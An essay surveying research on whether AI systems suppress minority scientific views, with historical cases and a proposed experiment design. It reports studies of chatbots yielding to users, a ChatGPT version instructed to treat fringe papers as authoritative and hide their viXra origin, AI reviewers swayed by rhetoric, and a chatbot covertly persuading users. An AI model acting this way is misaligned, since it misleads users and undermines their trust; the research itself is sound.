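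Barry Marshall and Robin Warren showed in the 1980s that a bacterium, *Helicobacter pylori*, is the main cause of stomach ulcers. In the usual story, researchers had dropped the bacterial theory because of one 1954 study, in which the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer examined 1,180 people and found no bacteria in their stomachs. He had used a stain that shows this kind of bacterium poorly. Philosophers have often used the story as a real-world example of Zollman's model.

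Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, checked it against 162 English-language papers on the causes of ulcers from 1943 to 1953. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, and only one discussed the idea in any detail, while 145 used the word "acid" or a variant. The bacterial theory had almost vanished before Palmer published, so his study can't have caused its decline. Radomski and colleagues add that when a flawed study circulates widely, more people get the chance to spot the flaw, which the model leaves out.

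A fair hearing in 1954 would have been short. The best evidence was a small, inconclusive 1940 study by Freedberg and Barron, who had found spiral bacteria in ulcer patients. The main replies were Palmer's large study and the common belief that bacteria found in ulcers had arrived after the damage. Palmer's study could already be answered, because Freedberg and Barron, whose paper he cited, had warned about the stain he used. The bacterial explanation had almost no support, which was understandable because other researchers had failed to reproduce earlier claims about bacteria and an operation that reduced stomach acid worked well.

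A doctor who read all this should still have considered acid the more likely cause. But she would have known that the largest study against a bacterial cause had used a doubtful method, and that repeating it with a silver stain would be a good test. The first requirement is hard to apply here because there was hardly anyone left to ask whether the wording was fair, so a checker would have had to go back to the 1940 paper.

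**Continental drift in 1930.** Alfred Wegener had proposed in 1912 that the continents were once joined. His best evidence was that fossils and rock formations matched across the Atlantic. Critics mainly replied that no known force could push continents through solid rock, and the physicist Harold Jeffreys had calculated that the forces Wegener suggested were far too weak. The geologist Arthur Holmes answered that slow currents of hot rock beneath the crust might carry the continents along, but he had little direct evidence.

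Most American geologists were hostile to continental drift, but the theory had serious defenders in South Africa and some in Europe. "Few geologists accept it" would have been accurate but would have hidden this regional difference, which mattered because the southern geologists worked with some of the most relevant rocks. A fair hearing would have left a reader unconvinced but curious about Holmes's currents. Most geologists accepted drift only in the 1960s, after new evidence from the sea floor.

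By 1958, several large studies had linked cigarettes to lung cancer. The eminent statistician Ronald Fisher objected that the same genes might predispose people both to smoke and to develop cancer. He noted that identical twins were more alike in their smoking habits than fraternal twins. Fisher was a paid consultant to the tobacco industry, so a rule against hearing people with a financial interest would have excluded him. He still deserved a fair hearing, because his objection was specific and other scientists could check it.

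In 1959, Jerome Cornfield and his colleagues showed that if smokers had nine times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers, and a gene explained the entire difference, the gene would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers. Nobody had found such a gene, and Fisher still had no good answer to this argument when he died in 1962.

The tobacco industry kept telling the public that the question was open. Miller dates the end of the dissent on smoking to the mid-2000s. The dissent failed the requirement on support more badly each year, and it left out Cornfield's objection. A fair account of the genetic theory written in 1990 would have needed only two or three sentences. It would have given Fisher's idea, the twin evidence and Cornfield's objection, and said that nobody had answered the objection and almost no specialist still held the theory.

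## How AI systems treat minority scientific positions

A chatbot can describe an unpopular theory fairly in two or three sentences, but it may not do so unless asked. If chatbots mostly repeat what most specialists think and leave out other views, premise 2 holds for science whatever the user believes. Scientists also use AI to find papers, suggest hypotheses and review each other's work. If AI favours the majority view in these tasks, some challenges may never be made, which is how premise 5 would apply to science.

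### Why models lean towards the majority

A language model learns from text, and most scientific text reflects the accepted view. A model trained only on the ulcer papers that Radomski and colleagues checked could have written at length about acid but very little about infection.

A model can also favour the majority theory more strongly than the literature does. Suppose 90% of what a model learned from favours theory A and 10% favours theory B. If each reply backed one theory, chosen in those proportions, one user in ten would read that B is right, but none would if the model always gave the most likely answer. Many systems fall somewhere in between. For example, a setting that squares the odds turns 9 to 1 into 81 to 1, so only one user in 82 would read that B is right. A reply that describes both theories avoids the problem.

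*ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) describes a similar flattening in opinion surveys. When models imitated members of different US social groups, their answers varied less than real people's. The paper attributes this to training that rewards the most probable answer, which is usually the dominant view in the training data. The same training also produces models' answers about scientific theories, although these differ from survey opinions.

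Many chatbots search the web or a database before they answer, which can add to their lean toward majority views. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) argues that AI research agents will favour highly cited papers and established methods. A researcher who relies on these agents might never see a paper in another language or one whose unusual method challenges the consensus. This is a prediction, and people who search for papers themselves also tend to start with the most cited.

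There is also some evidence that AI systems miss relevant papers when they search. Guo, Tikhanovskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Evaluation of LLM World Models*, asked AI systems for the evidence behind one theory of superconductors. The systems missed important papers in their own database because those papers never mentioned the theory by name. Researchers with an unusual view often use their own vocabulary, so a search that matches words could easily miss their work.

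Models also tend to settle on one safe answer. In *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026) repeatedly asked leading models to prove that there are infinitely many primes. Mathematicians know at least 200 proofs, but the models gave only Euclid's. In 100 attempts at writing about a famous physicist, they named about 6% of the people on Wikipedia's list, most often Einstein. When explicitly asked for alternatives, the models gave more varied answers, but still much less variety than was available.

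Euclid's proof is a good answer, and most people would think of Einstein first too. One user loses little by getting the standard answer, but more is lost when millions get the same one and few know there are others to ask for.

### When the lean helps the reader

Favouring the majority view serves most readers well on most questions. Someone who wants to know whether a vaccine is safe usually can't evaluate the trials, and the opinion of most specialists is a much better guide than that of the most confident outsider.

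Hearing the minority's case can make readers less accurate. Suppose the majority is right on 950 of 1,000 scientific questions, and readers who hear the minority's case switch to it 40% of the time when the majority is wrong and 10% of the time when the majority is right. They would correct 20 errors and make 95 new ones. If the majority were right on only 600 questions, the same readers would correct 160 errors and make 60 new ones. At these invented rates, hearing the minority's case makes readers more accurate only when the majority is wrong more than a fifth of the time.

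This is a good argument for replies that favor the majority view, but a weaker one for replies that omit the minority view. A reply can give a theory's best evidence and add that one specialist in twenty accepts it, and readers who know that should be less likely to abandon the majority view when it is right. A field may also need a few people to keep working on an idea that is probably wrong, so accuracy today is not the only consideration.

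A model's tendency to favour the majority view does the most harm where consensus is weak. If 55% of specialists favour one theory and 45% another, a model that always gives the most likely answer makes the question seem settled.

It also does harm where a consensus is changing, because the papers that supported the old view remain after specialists change their minds. After most geologists accepted continental drift, for example, decades of earlier textbooks would still have outnumbered the new papers for years. Guo and colleagues saw a small case of this when some systems cited early evidence about how electrons pair up in certain superconductors but didn't mention later research, also in the database, that had revised the conclusion.

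### When the user doubts the consensus

Cheon (2026), in *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, tested whether the majority view or the user's view influences models more when the two conflict. Three small models that anyone can download (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B) produced 135,000 responses about climate change, vaccine safety and evolution to users who sounded neutral, concerned, mildly sceptical or strongly sceptical. Cheon mainly counted phrases that asserted the consensus, hedged, or presented the two sides as equal.

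On climate change, none of the models retreated into false balance:

- Llama asserted the consensus almost three times as often to strongly sceptical users as to neutral ones.
- Qwen softened its tone but kept its position, and asserted the consensus somewhat more often.
- Mistral's answers hardly changed.

Mistral may have held steady only because it barely detected the scepticism. Cheon trained a simple classifier to tell from a model's internal activity whether the user was neutral or strongly sceptical. The classifier was always right for Llama and Qwen, but only 72% of the time for Mistral.

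Llama was less dependable on vaccines, where its rebuttals of myths became slightly weaker when the user was sceptical. Qwen behaved much as it had on climate. The results changed again in longer conversations. When a user grew more sceptical about climate change over five turns, Llama ended up stating the facts less firmly but rebutting myths more firmly.

None of this settles how the leading chatbots behave, and Cheon leaves the question open. Cheon's three models are far smaller, date from 2024 or earlier, and lack the instructions and filters that companies build into their products. Each also behaved differently, so there is no common pattern to extend to other models.

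*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) provides better evidence on this point. In 7,500 conversations with systems from six companies, scripted users revealed a randomly assigned political identity through small talk, asked a question and then pressed twice for a direct answer. On climate change, five of the six systems kept their position with every user, while Grok accommodated sceptics the most. All six went along with users on whether pineapple belongs on pizza, so they could give way.

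Such results can go out of date quickly. Timoneda compared two versions of Grok and found that the newer one no longer accommodated liberal users on abortion but still accommodated conservatives.

On settled science, AI systems usually seem to side with the majority. That is good when users repeat climate myths, but it tells us little about how these systems treat sound challenges, because the sceptical users were wrong. A system that answered every doubt by restating the consensus would do well in both studies, but it would also dismiss the teacher's colleague.

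### Ten fringe papers and a set of instructions

The lean towards majority positions is easy to reverse deliberately. Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models eroding science understanding*, reversed it using papers from viXra, an online archive of alternative science. They set up two custom versions of ChatGPT, one for questions about gravitational waves and the other for the fine-structure constant, which is about 1/137 and measures the strength of the electromagnetic force. No accepted theory explains the constant's value.

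The researchers gave each version of the model ten fringe papers and told it to treat them as authoritative. They also told it not to compare the papers with mainstream physics or give references that would lead back to viXra. Choosing the papers took about ten hours per topic. Setting up each version took a few more hours and didn't require retraining the model.

Two physicists then marked the answers out of ten. Standard ChatGPT, which used GPT-5.1, scored between 6 and 10. The fringe version never scored more than 2 on gravitational waves, and most of its marks on the fine-structure constant were zero. But the fringe answers were fluent and detailed, and the team members who weren't physicists could not have spotted the difference without help. The study didn't test any other lay readers, so it isn't known how many people these answers would fool.

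In one answer, the chatbot treated ten papers with ten rival explanations of the fine-structure constant as if they agreed. The explanations use such things as sphere packing, knots, the golden ratio and chaos theory, but the chatbot wrote that the literature "consistently" treats the constant as the result of a deeper law. A reader would think that physicists had reached a consensus, when hardly any of them accept even one of the ten theories.

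Collins and colleagues also explain that physicists avoid being taken in by such papers mostly by not reading them. Years of talking and working with other specialists teach them whose claims to take seriously, so they can dismiss a fringe paper without much deliberation. A language model has no such experience. On this account, it usually gives mainstream answers only because mainstream physics dominates the text it learned from.

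The account fits how easily ten papers and some instructions changed the answers, but a model may learn more from text alone than the account implies. The standard ChatGPT correctly identified the golden-ratio formulas as coincidence, and a model can learn about a scientist's reputation from journals and citations.

Models seem to struggle when there is no standard discussion to draw on. Collins and colleagues asked several of them to write up an invented discovery by LIGO, a gravitational-wave detector, of a system containing a neutron star of 10 solar masses and a black hole of 1,000. Neutron stars can't be heavier than about 2.5 solar masses, but only one or two of the models identified this error. None identified that LIGO could not have detected a system with such a heavy black hole.

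The physicists' habit doesn't give outsiders a fair hearing either. It saves the physicists a lot of time and is nearly always right, but they would treat an outsider with a good idea like any other outsider. A chatbot has less excuse for copying the habit, since reading one more paper takes it almost no effort.

The same model wrote equally polished defences of mainstream and fringe physics. Fluency can therefore help either side, and a reader can't tell from the prose whether a reply defends a mainstream or a fringe view.

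### Describing a dispute that is still open

Minority scientific positions are harder to handle than climate myths or fringe physics, because qualified researchers support them with real evidence. Nobody seems to have published a direct audit of how current models present such positions. The closest study, by Guo and colleagues, covered superconductors that work at unusually high temperatures. Researchers discovered these materials in 1986, and specialists still disagree about how they work.

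Twelve experts wrote 67 questions about the field, and members of the panel then graded six AI systems' answers without knowing which system had written each one. One criterion was whether an answer gave several perspectives where specialists disagree. Google's NotebookLM scored highest on this criterion, ahead of four general chatbots that searched the web. It worked from 1,726 papers that the researchers had collected with the experts' guidance. But the researchers had also told it to summarize the main points of view, which may explain part of its lead, and the experts thought it sometimes overdid this.

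The experts also complained that the systems confused speculation with accepted findings while sounding authoritative. This makes speculative ideas look better supported than they are, which is not what we would expect from a system that always sides with the majority. A minority position could be left out of one answer and presented as established in the next.

The answers date from December 2024, and models have improved greatly since then. The grading also covered only part of what makes a hearing fair. An answer could score well on balance if it mentioned a minority theory, even in terms that the theory's supporters would reject.

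Some experts got better answers when they asked follow-up questions, but the study didn't grade those answers. Users can ask about a minority position if they know it exists, but most lay users don't know.

AI could also help by measuring how much support each theory has. Cheng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?*, tried this for superconductivity. They started with 179,538 publications from 1950 to 2025 and kept the most cited tenth from each year. They then used a model to score each paper from 0 to 5 for its support of each of nine rival mechanisms, and 5,446 papers supported at least one. By these scores, one early explanation dominated until the late 1980s, when the discovery of new materials split the field among several competitors. This matches what specialists already knew, so the method seems to work at least roughly.

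A chatbot with access to such a map could report that a theory has few supporters, or that its support is growing. But the researchers used citation counts to discard nine tenths of the literature before the AI read anything, and a small group's papers are the most likely to be removed this way. Some of their later analyses also multiply each paper's score by its citations and give less weight to older techniques. At the rate they chose, a method introduced in 1986 counts for about 14% as much as one introduced in 2026. These choices are reasonable for tracking influence, but they make unpopular ideas look less popular than they are.

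Cheng and colleagues warn that a theory with fewer papers isn't necessarily wrong. Their method counts papers rather than researchers, so one busy laboratory could make a theory seem to have many supporters. It also doesn't distinguish citations that support a paper from those that attack it.

Even a summary of a single study can leave out the detail a challenge depends on. In 2025 Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee compared 4,900 AI summaries with the scientific texts they summarized. Most of the ten models often stated results more broadly than the original had, for example by turning "the treatment worked in this study" into "the treatment works". Prompting the models to be accurate did not fix this. In a direct comparison, the odds of a broad generalization were nearly five times as high for AI summaries as for human ones.

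This could matter more for the teacher than any tendency to favour the majority view. If the chatbot shortens "homework raised attainment among teenagers" to "homework raises attainment", her colleague's objection no longer seems to apply to anything in the reply.

### AI reviewers

Scientists with unpopular views also depend on peer reviewers, who advise journals and conferences on what to publish. AI has begun to do some of this work. In 2026 the AI conference AAAI provided an AI review for each of its 22,977 main submissions, alongside the human reviews.

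Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, had 45 scientists judge 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. On a combined measure of correctness, significance and evidence, a reviewer based on GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%, compared with 48.2% for the top-rated human reviewer for each paper. About a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms were ones that no human had raised.

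But the AI reviewers overlapped with each other by 21.0%, compared with 3.1% for the humans. The AI reviewers used models from three companies, so using models from different companies doesn't guarantee different opinions. The instructions may explain part of the gap. The researchers allowed each AI reviewer at most five criticisms, while the human reviews averaged almost nine, and this limit may have steered all the AI reviewers towards the most obvious problems.

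Overlap between reviewers matters for unusual work because one reviewer who sees a paper's merit may be enough to make an editor look again. If three reviewers each have a 30% chance of seeing it and judge independently, the chance that at least one does is 66%, compared with 30% if they always agree. AI reviewers fall between these two cases, and at 21% overlap they still differ on most points.

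Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, found a similar but smaller tendency in 75,800 reviews for ICLR, another AI conference. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity between reviews of different papers was 0.486 for AI-written reviews and 0.467 for the rest. The difference was larger when the researchers generated new AI reviews for 60 of the papers. AI reviews of the same paper had an average similarity of 0.882, compared with 0.811 for human reviews.

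The researchers also had an AI rewrite papers to please AI reviewers without improving the science. Scores rose by 0.45 points on average, and the rewritten papers became more like one another. If authors do this routinely, papers could become more uniform even without reviewers rejecting unusual ones.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, changed one aspect of style at a time in 120 papers to see which kinds of wording affected AI reviewers' scores. More cautious claims about a paper's novelty lowered its overall score by an average of 0.35 points, while more emphasis on its comparisons and results raised the score by 0.29. The effects varied between reviewers and sometimes reversed. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI reviews science*, also found that AI reviewers penalized cautious writing, and that they favoured prestigious institutions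 and gave way to confident rebuttals that offered no evidence.

These habits would hurt a careful researcher who admits how uncertain her unpopular theory is, and help a crank who never concedes anything. Human reviewers may share some of them. None of these studies compared AI reviews of papers that support a field's accepted view with AI reviews of papers that challenge it, so any bias against minority positions is still an inference.

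### Ideas that AI rarely suggests

AI can also affect which challenges scientists think of. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 26 models the puzzles behind recent papers in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, and asked for hypotheses. They then invited the papers' authors to rate the hypotheses, and 5,259 scientists provided usable ratings.

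The models hardly ever suggested that an expected effect might not exist. Human authors seldom do this either (in 0.8% of papers), but every model did so much less often. In 90.6% of the cases where human authors had proposed such a hypothesis, none of the models did. "Homework makes no difference to seven-year-olds" is a hypothesis of this type, and many sound challenges to users' views take the same form.

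The scientists who ran the studies had an advantage, since they knew their field and perhaps had early results. But the gap remained when the models got more background or could search the web. Bao and colleagues suspect the training data is the cause, because scientists publish far fewer studies that found nothing. Training models to please users doesn't seem to be the main cause, since models without that training were not consistently better.

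The results on variety were more encouraging, as they showed that AI does not have to narrow the range of ideas. Older-style models that answer at once gave hypotheses similar to one another, but reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, gave hypotheses as varied as the human authors' own.

Scientists may themselves narrow the range of ideas their field pursues. Those in the study were more willing to pursue hypotheses that resembled their own work, and they gave a hypothesis's probability of being true more than twice as much weight as its novelty. An AI could offer five different ideas and still leave a field less varied if everyone picks the familiar one. However, the scientists knew that the hypotheses came from AI and might have chosen differently if a colleague had suggested them.

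*Evolving Roles of LLMs in Scientific Innovation* (2025) warns that unconventional work will be at a disadvantage when models trained on the same literature both produce research and evaluate it. Bao and colleagues' results only partly support this. The AI judges they tested rated AI hypotheses as more novel than the human authors' own, which suggests a shared bias. But the judges also scored almost everything in the upper middle of the scale. Such judges would probably not screen out an unconventional idea, but they would not screen out most bad ones either.

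### Whether science is becoming more uniform

If these effects are adding up, they might be visible across the scientific literature. Bao and colleagues looked for them in the abstracts of 38.9 million papers in medicine and social science from 2010 to 2025. The share of abstracts that didn't report a null result had been falling, but it rose after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. In medicine, papers also became more tightly clustered around the centre of the field.

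The timing doesn't prove that AI was responsible. Researchers may, for instance, have moved towards large datasets, in which real effects are easier to detect. AI polishing is probably not the explanation, because when Bao and colleagues had an AI polish 100,000 abstracts from 2019, the share of statements reporting no effect stayed the same.

In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed the full text of 2.5 million papers in five disciplines and found that most trends in vocabulary, structure and range of topics continued as before. AI has clearly changed some vocabulary, however. Of 14,484 common words, 796 surged after 2022, including "underscore", while 199 declined, including "good". Use of "delve" rose sharply, then fell sharply in 2025.

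The range of topics stayed flat in physics and mathematics. It narrowed in computer science, but this began years before ChatGPT and has slowed slightly since 2021. In the health and life sciences, it seemed to narrow faster after 2022, but most of the apparent narrowing disappeared when the researchers removed 105 stock phrases about matters such as licensing and authors' contributions. Anyone who measures similarity between papers could mistake changes in such phrases for a change in the science.

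The two studies don't directly contradict each other. Only Bao and colleagues counted reports of no effect, and the two teams took their papers from different databases and only partly from the same fields. The studies come closest to measuring the same thing when they look at the range of topics, and there the full-text analysis gives more reason to doubt that AI has so far narrowed science. Published papers also lag behind the research they describe, so they won't yet show the effects of the newest models.

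Bekkerman and colleagues' method would probably miss the loss of a minority position because it averages the differences between pairs of papers. If 1% of a field's papers defend an unpopular theory, only about 2% of pairs include one of them, so the average would barely change if they all disappeared. To check whether minority positions are disappearing, researchers could count the papers that support each rival theory every year, as the superconductivity study did, but without excluding rarely cited papers.

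## How to test for suppression experimentally

To find out whether an AI reply makes people drop a challenge, researchers would have to choose at random who gets one. Counting papers could show that an unpopular theory is losing supporters, but not that AI replies are the reason. Researchers would also have to vary whether the challenge is sound, since a reply that stops people wasting time on a bad objection helps them. No published study seems to have both randomized the replies and varied the soundness of the challenges.

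Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, came nearest to testing this. They asked non-experts which of two statements about a little-known scientific or technological development was true. In one version, participants could question an AI that argued for whichever statement the researchers had assigned it, true or false. People chose correctly 51% of the time before the conversation and 49% after it. In another version, two AIs argued for opposite statements, and accuracy rose from 41% to 58%, although these participants had more room to improve because they started lower. In neither version did anyone defend a view against another person's objection. The researchers recorded which statement people chose, but not whether they looked into the other side.

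A study of suppression could run like this:

1. A participant picks a side in a scientific dispute, rates their confidence from 0 to 100 and writes down their reasons.
2. They read a short challenge to their view from another person. It is sound for half of the participants and unsound for the rest.
3. They read either an AI reply that defends their view or an unrelated text of the same length.
4. They can open the challenger's full case or move on.

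### Building sound and unsound challenges

Settled disputes are the best source of challenges, because specialists can now agree on which objections deserved attention at the time. For example, a 1954 study examined 1,180 people and found no bacteria in their stomachs. Participants who read about it might conclude that bacteria probably don't cause ulcers. A sound challenge would be that the study used a stain that shows the kind of bacterium that causes ulcers poorly, while an unsound one would be that it examined too few people to detect a common bacterium.

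Everyone in the AI groups could then get an identical reply. In it, the AI might point out that the study covered 1,180 people, more than any other, and that an operation to reduce stomach acid works well. This answers the complaint about numbers but doesn't address the problem with the stain. An ideal reader would drop the unsound challenge and examine the sound one. Because everyone reads the same text, its length, polish and citations can't explain any difference between the groups.

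The ulcer dispute is too famous to use, since many people know how it ended. Carro and colleagues show how to check whether participants already know the answer. Before hearing any arguments, their groups picked the true statement between 41% and 52% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. Researchers could run the same check on each dispute and discard any that too many people get right.

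One dispute would not be enough, because the result might depend on a quirk of that story. With twenty or so, the researchers could include some in which the challenged view turned out to be correct. If the challengers always turned out to be right, the study would only test whether people side with whoever is right. A challenge can be sound even when the view it challenges is correct. For example, the colleague's point about homework would still be sound if homework does help seven-year-olds.

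Specialists should also read each challenge with and without the AI reply, and say whether a careful reader should look into the challenge further. If the reply answers a sound challenge, people are right to stop, and the researchers should leave that pair out or analyse it separately. Without this check, the researchers couldn't tell suppression from a good answer.

People don't care about obscure disputes. Writing down reasons for a position creates some commitment, but much less than a teacher has to homework after years of setting it. A second set of challenges could therefore target beliefs that participants already hold. Most of these beliefs concern questions that are still unsettled, so the researchers would have to rely on specialists' current judgement of which challenges are sound and drop any on which the specialists disagree.

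### What to compare the reply with

The unrelated text keeps reading time about the same in both groups. The unrelated chats in *Just the Facts* served a similar purpose.

An unrelated text may also distract people from the challenge, which would hide some of the AI reply's effect. To check for this, a small extra group could go straight from the challenge to the option of opening the full case. Another group could use an ordinary search engine for a few minutes, as many people would without a chatbot.

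Further groups would show which features of the reply matter. The standard reply is polished, has real citations and defends the participant's view. Each alternative changes one thing, as in the experiments that removed one ingredient at a time from conversations about conspiracy theories:

| Feature | Standard reply | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Polished | Clumsy, with the same claims |
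| Citations | Real and relevant | None, or random ones |
| Position | Defends the participant's view | Concedes the challenge, or gives both sides |

To hold the claims fixed, the researchers could list them, write them up in both good and bad prose, and have people who don't know the study's purpose check that both versions include every claim. The random citations would test whether references discourage people from examining a challenge even when the references don't support any of the claims. Earlier experiments had conflicting results on whether bad references raise trust.

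A reply that concedes could also stop people from thinking further, because they may accept that the challenger is right without checking. This would matter most for the unsound challenges.

To test whether reasonable deference explains the result, researchers could truthfully tell a separate group that the AI defends whatever view it receives. If people in this group still drop sound challenges, deference to a good source can't be the explanation.

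### Measuring whether people examine a challenge

Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, point out that most experiments measure changes in attitude. They recommend also studying whether people verify an AI's claims, defer to them or evaluate them critically. A study of suppression needs several measures of this kind, because each can mislead when used alone:

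| Outcome | How to measure it | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Opening the challenger's full case | Record who opens the page and how long they stay | Some people only want to find flaws |
| Restating the challenge | Ask people who agree with it whether the restatement is fair | People may copy the challenger's wording |
| Quality of counterarguments | Have trained raters score the participant's best answer to the challenge | People may repeat the AI's points |
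| Belief change | Compare confidence before and after | Confidence can stay the same after careful thought or none |
| Willingness to talk to the challenger | Offer a real ten-minute chat | Busy or shy people may decline anyway |

The main outcome should be whether participants open the page with the full case, measured before they are asked to restate the challenge. Restating a challenge makes people think about it, which might be the only reason they then open the page.

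Language models may not be good enough at judging arguments to score thousands of counterarguments. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) found that models could not accurately judge how strong arguments were. People's impressions aren't reliable either. In Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, participants often disagreed about which online comments were most convincing. Raters should therefore use a checklist of questions, such as whether the answer addresses the stain at all.

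In one of their conspiracy experiments, Costello and colleagues had participants write a social media post before and after talking to the AI and rate how likely they would be to share it. Researchers studying suppression could also collect posts before and after the conversation. The second post would show whether people still mention the challenge when describing their view to others.

The researchers should repeat all these measures a few weeks later, without the AI. People may only have put off thinking about the challenge, or forgotten both it and the reply. Unaided follow-ups can give considerably different results. Rani and colleagues, for example, found that conversations with an AI helped people judge the headlines they had discussed but not new ones. Effects on opinion also fade. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla,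 2026) reports a preliminary test in which people who discussed social media with a chatbot that favoured it became 0.17 standard deviations more positive about it. Three weeks later, the difference was 0.10.

### Telling suppression from a good answer

Suppose that, without AI, 60% of participants examine the sound challenge and 50% examine the unsound one. These are the invented rates from the example that introduced the idea of discrimination. The AI groups could then produce any of these results:

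| Sound challenge examined | Unsound challenge examined | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 15% | Good answering |
| 35% | 15% | Suppression, though people discriminate better |
| 35% | 25% | Suppression, and people discriminate no better |
| 60% | 50% | Neither, because the reply had no effect |
| 75% | 65% | Neither, because the reply made people more curious |

A fall to 35% counts as suppression even if people discriminate better, because the reply contained nothing that answered the sound challenge.

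Some people may have a good reason not to open the page. They may have accepted the challenge immediately, in which case their confidence should have fallen. Or they may have learned the challenger's case from a reply that gave both sides, in which case they should be able to restate it and respond to it well. The researchers should therefore count a fall in page openings as probable suppression only if people also restate the challenge no better than the comparison group and remain as confident as before.

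Researchers should publish these rules before they collect data. Otherwise, with five outcomes and several versions of the reply, they could find something that looks like suppression in almost any set of results. Clear rules also help others check the analysis. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that the journal flagged the 2024 paper on conspiracy beliefs because the manuscript did not match the published analysis. According to the notice, the corrected results match the originals in direction, statistical significance and substantive size.

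### How many participants it takes

A standard formula gives the number of people needed in each group:

*n per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × Σp(1 − p) ÷ δ²*

*p* is the share of a group that examines the challenge, and Σ is the sum of *p(1 − p)* over the groups being compared. *δ* is the smallest difference worth detecting. The value 1.96 sets the risk of a false positive at 5%, and 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size *δ*.

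With rates of 60%, 50%, 35% and 15%, the sum is 0.24 + 0.25 + 0.2275 + 0.1275 = 0.845. The gap between sound and unsound challenges grows from 10 points to 20, so *δ* is 0.10, and

*n = 7.84 × 0.845 ÷ 0.01 ≈ 660*

This makes about 2,650 people in all four groups. Detecting the fall from 60% to 35% in the examination of sound challenges is much easier:

*n = 7.84 × 0.4675 ÷ 0.0625 ≈ 60*

The study of discrimination needs about eleven times as many people per group because it must detect a smaller difference and estimate four rates instead of two.

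A study with 120 people could therefore detect a large amount of suppression but couldn't show that there was none. Even if it found no difference, the true change could still be a fall of 17 points. With 660 people per group, the margin would be about 5 points.

Testing the other versions of the reply requires more participants. If clumsy wording raised the share of people who examined a sound challenge from 35% to 45%, detecting the difference would take about 370 people per group. The study also needs extra participants to allow for dropout before the follow-up. About 81% of the people whom Velez and colleagues assigned to groups completed the final survey. At that rate, the main study would have to start with about 3,260 people to end with 2,650.

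### From required reading to ordinary use

Participants in this design have to read the AI's reply, whereas people outside an experiment can ignore it or never ask for one. Velez and colleagues show how much this can matter. They gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot for everyday tasks and randomly assigned some of them to a version that quietly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, attitudes had shifted by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 after a single conversation in which an AI openly argued against people's views.

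This is partly because the quiet chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people assigned to it never saw a mention. Its remarks were also brief, with a median of 54 words in the sentences that named the policy, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

If suppression shrank as much in ordinary use, the fall from 60% would be about 2.5 points instead of 25, and detecting it would take about 6,100 people per group. It may not shrink that much, because the chatbot had to wait for an opening, while someone who pastes in a colleague's objection has already raised the subject. If half the participants chose to consult the AI, and it affected only them, the fall would be 12.5 points, and detecting it would take about 250 people per group.

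For a more natural version of the study, researchers could recruit people who already use chatbots and ask for their views on several subjects. Weeks later, another participant would send each of them a challenge. The researchers would encourage a random half to ask a chatbot about it, leave the others to do as they liked, and compare the two halves. This would measure the effect of the encouragement, not the effect of reading a reply, but it would also show how often people turn to a chatbot when someone disagrees with them.

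Participants may also guess what the researchers want. If they see a large button marked "Read the full case", they may press it because they think a conscientious participant would. The link to the full case should be one of several, and participants should be free to finish without using any of them.

People can notice even subtle influence. Those who had used the quiet chatbot rated it 0.13 standard deviations higher on trying to persuade them than people with the ordinary version did. Researchers should ask participants what they thought the study was about, but only at the end, because the question can reveal the study's purpose. Hackenburg and colleagues never asked participants whether they thought they were talking to a human or an AI, since most took part in several conversations and the question could have affected later ones. Researchers also should not drop everyone who guesses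 the purpose correctly. If the AI reply makes the purpose easier to guess, dropping those people would make the groups no longer comparable.

### When the model changes

A chatbot may behave differently next month, and it may give different replies to two people who ask the same question. Wardle and colleagues argue that a randomized trial of an AI conversation can't control its most important part, the conversation itself. In the 2024 conspiracy study, the chatbot wrote about 1.4 million words from a one-paragraph instruction. Wardle and colleagues found that it often used techniques from motivational interviewing, such as open questions and affirmations, although the instruction hadn't mentioned them.

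Researchers can avoid most of this problem by generating each reply in advance, checking it and showing the same reply to everyone in the group. But a fixed reply can't address a participant's own reasons, which may make it less convincing than a real chatbot's. Researchers could check whether this matters by having a smaller group talk to a live model.

The researchers should also publish their exact instructions and the model's version, as *Just the Facts* did by naming the GPT-5.2 release of 11 December 2025. Repeating the study with replies from several companies' models would show whether the result applies to AI replies in general or only to one product's.

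### Why simulated participants won't do

Language models could play the participants at a fraction of the cost, but they would probably understate disagreement, which is the most important thing to measure. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, reran 100 human group discussions of a logic puzzle with AI agents, each starting with a real participant's first answer. Among the 45 groups in which every human had spoken, 51% of the human discussions ended in complete agreement, compared with 85% of the reruns using a model in its ordinary chat mode and 96% in its reasoning mode. When Shao reworded the puzzle to hide its well-known answer, 74% of the reasoning-mode groups agreed on a wrong answer.

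A study of suppression depends on participants who keep taking a challenge seriously when dropping it would be easier. If simulated participants give up their disagreements too readily, researchers could find suppression that wouldn't happen among humans, or miss a real difference because hardly anyone disagreed in either group.

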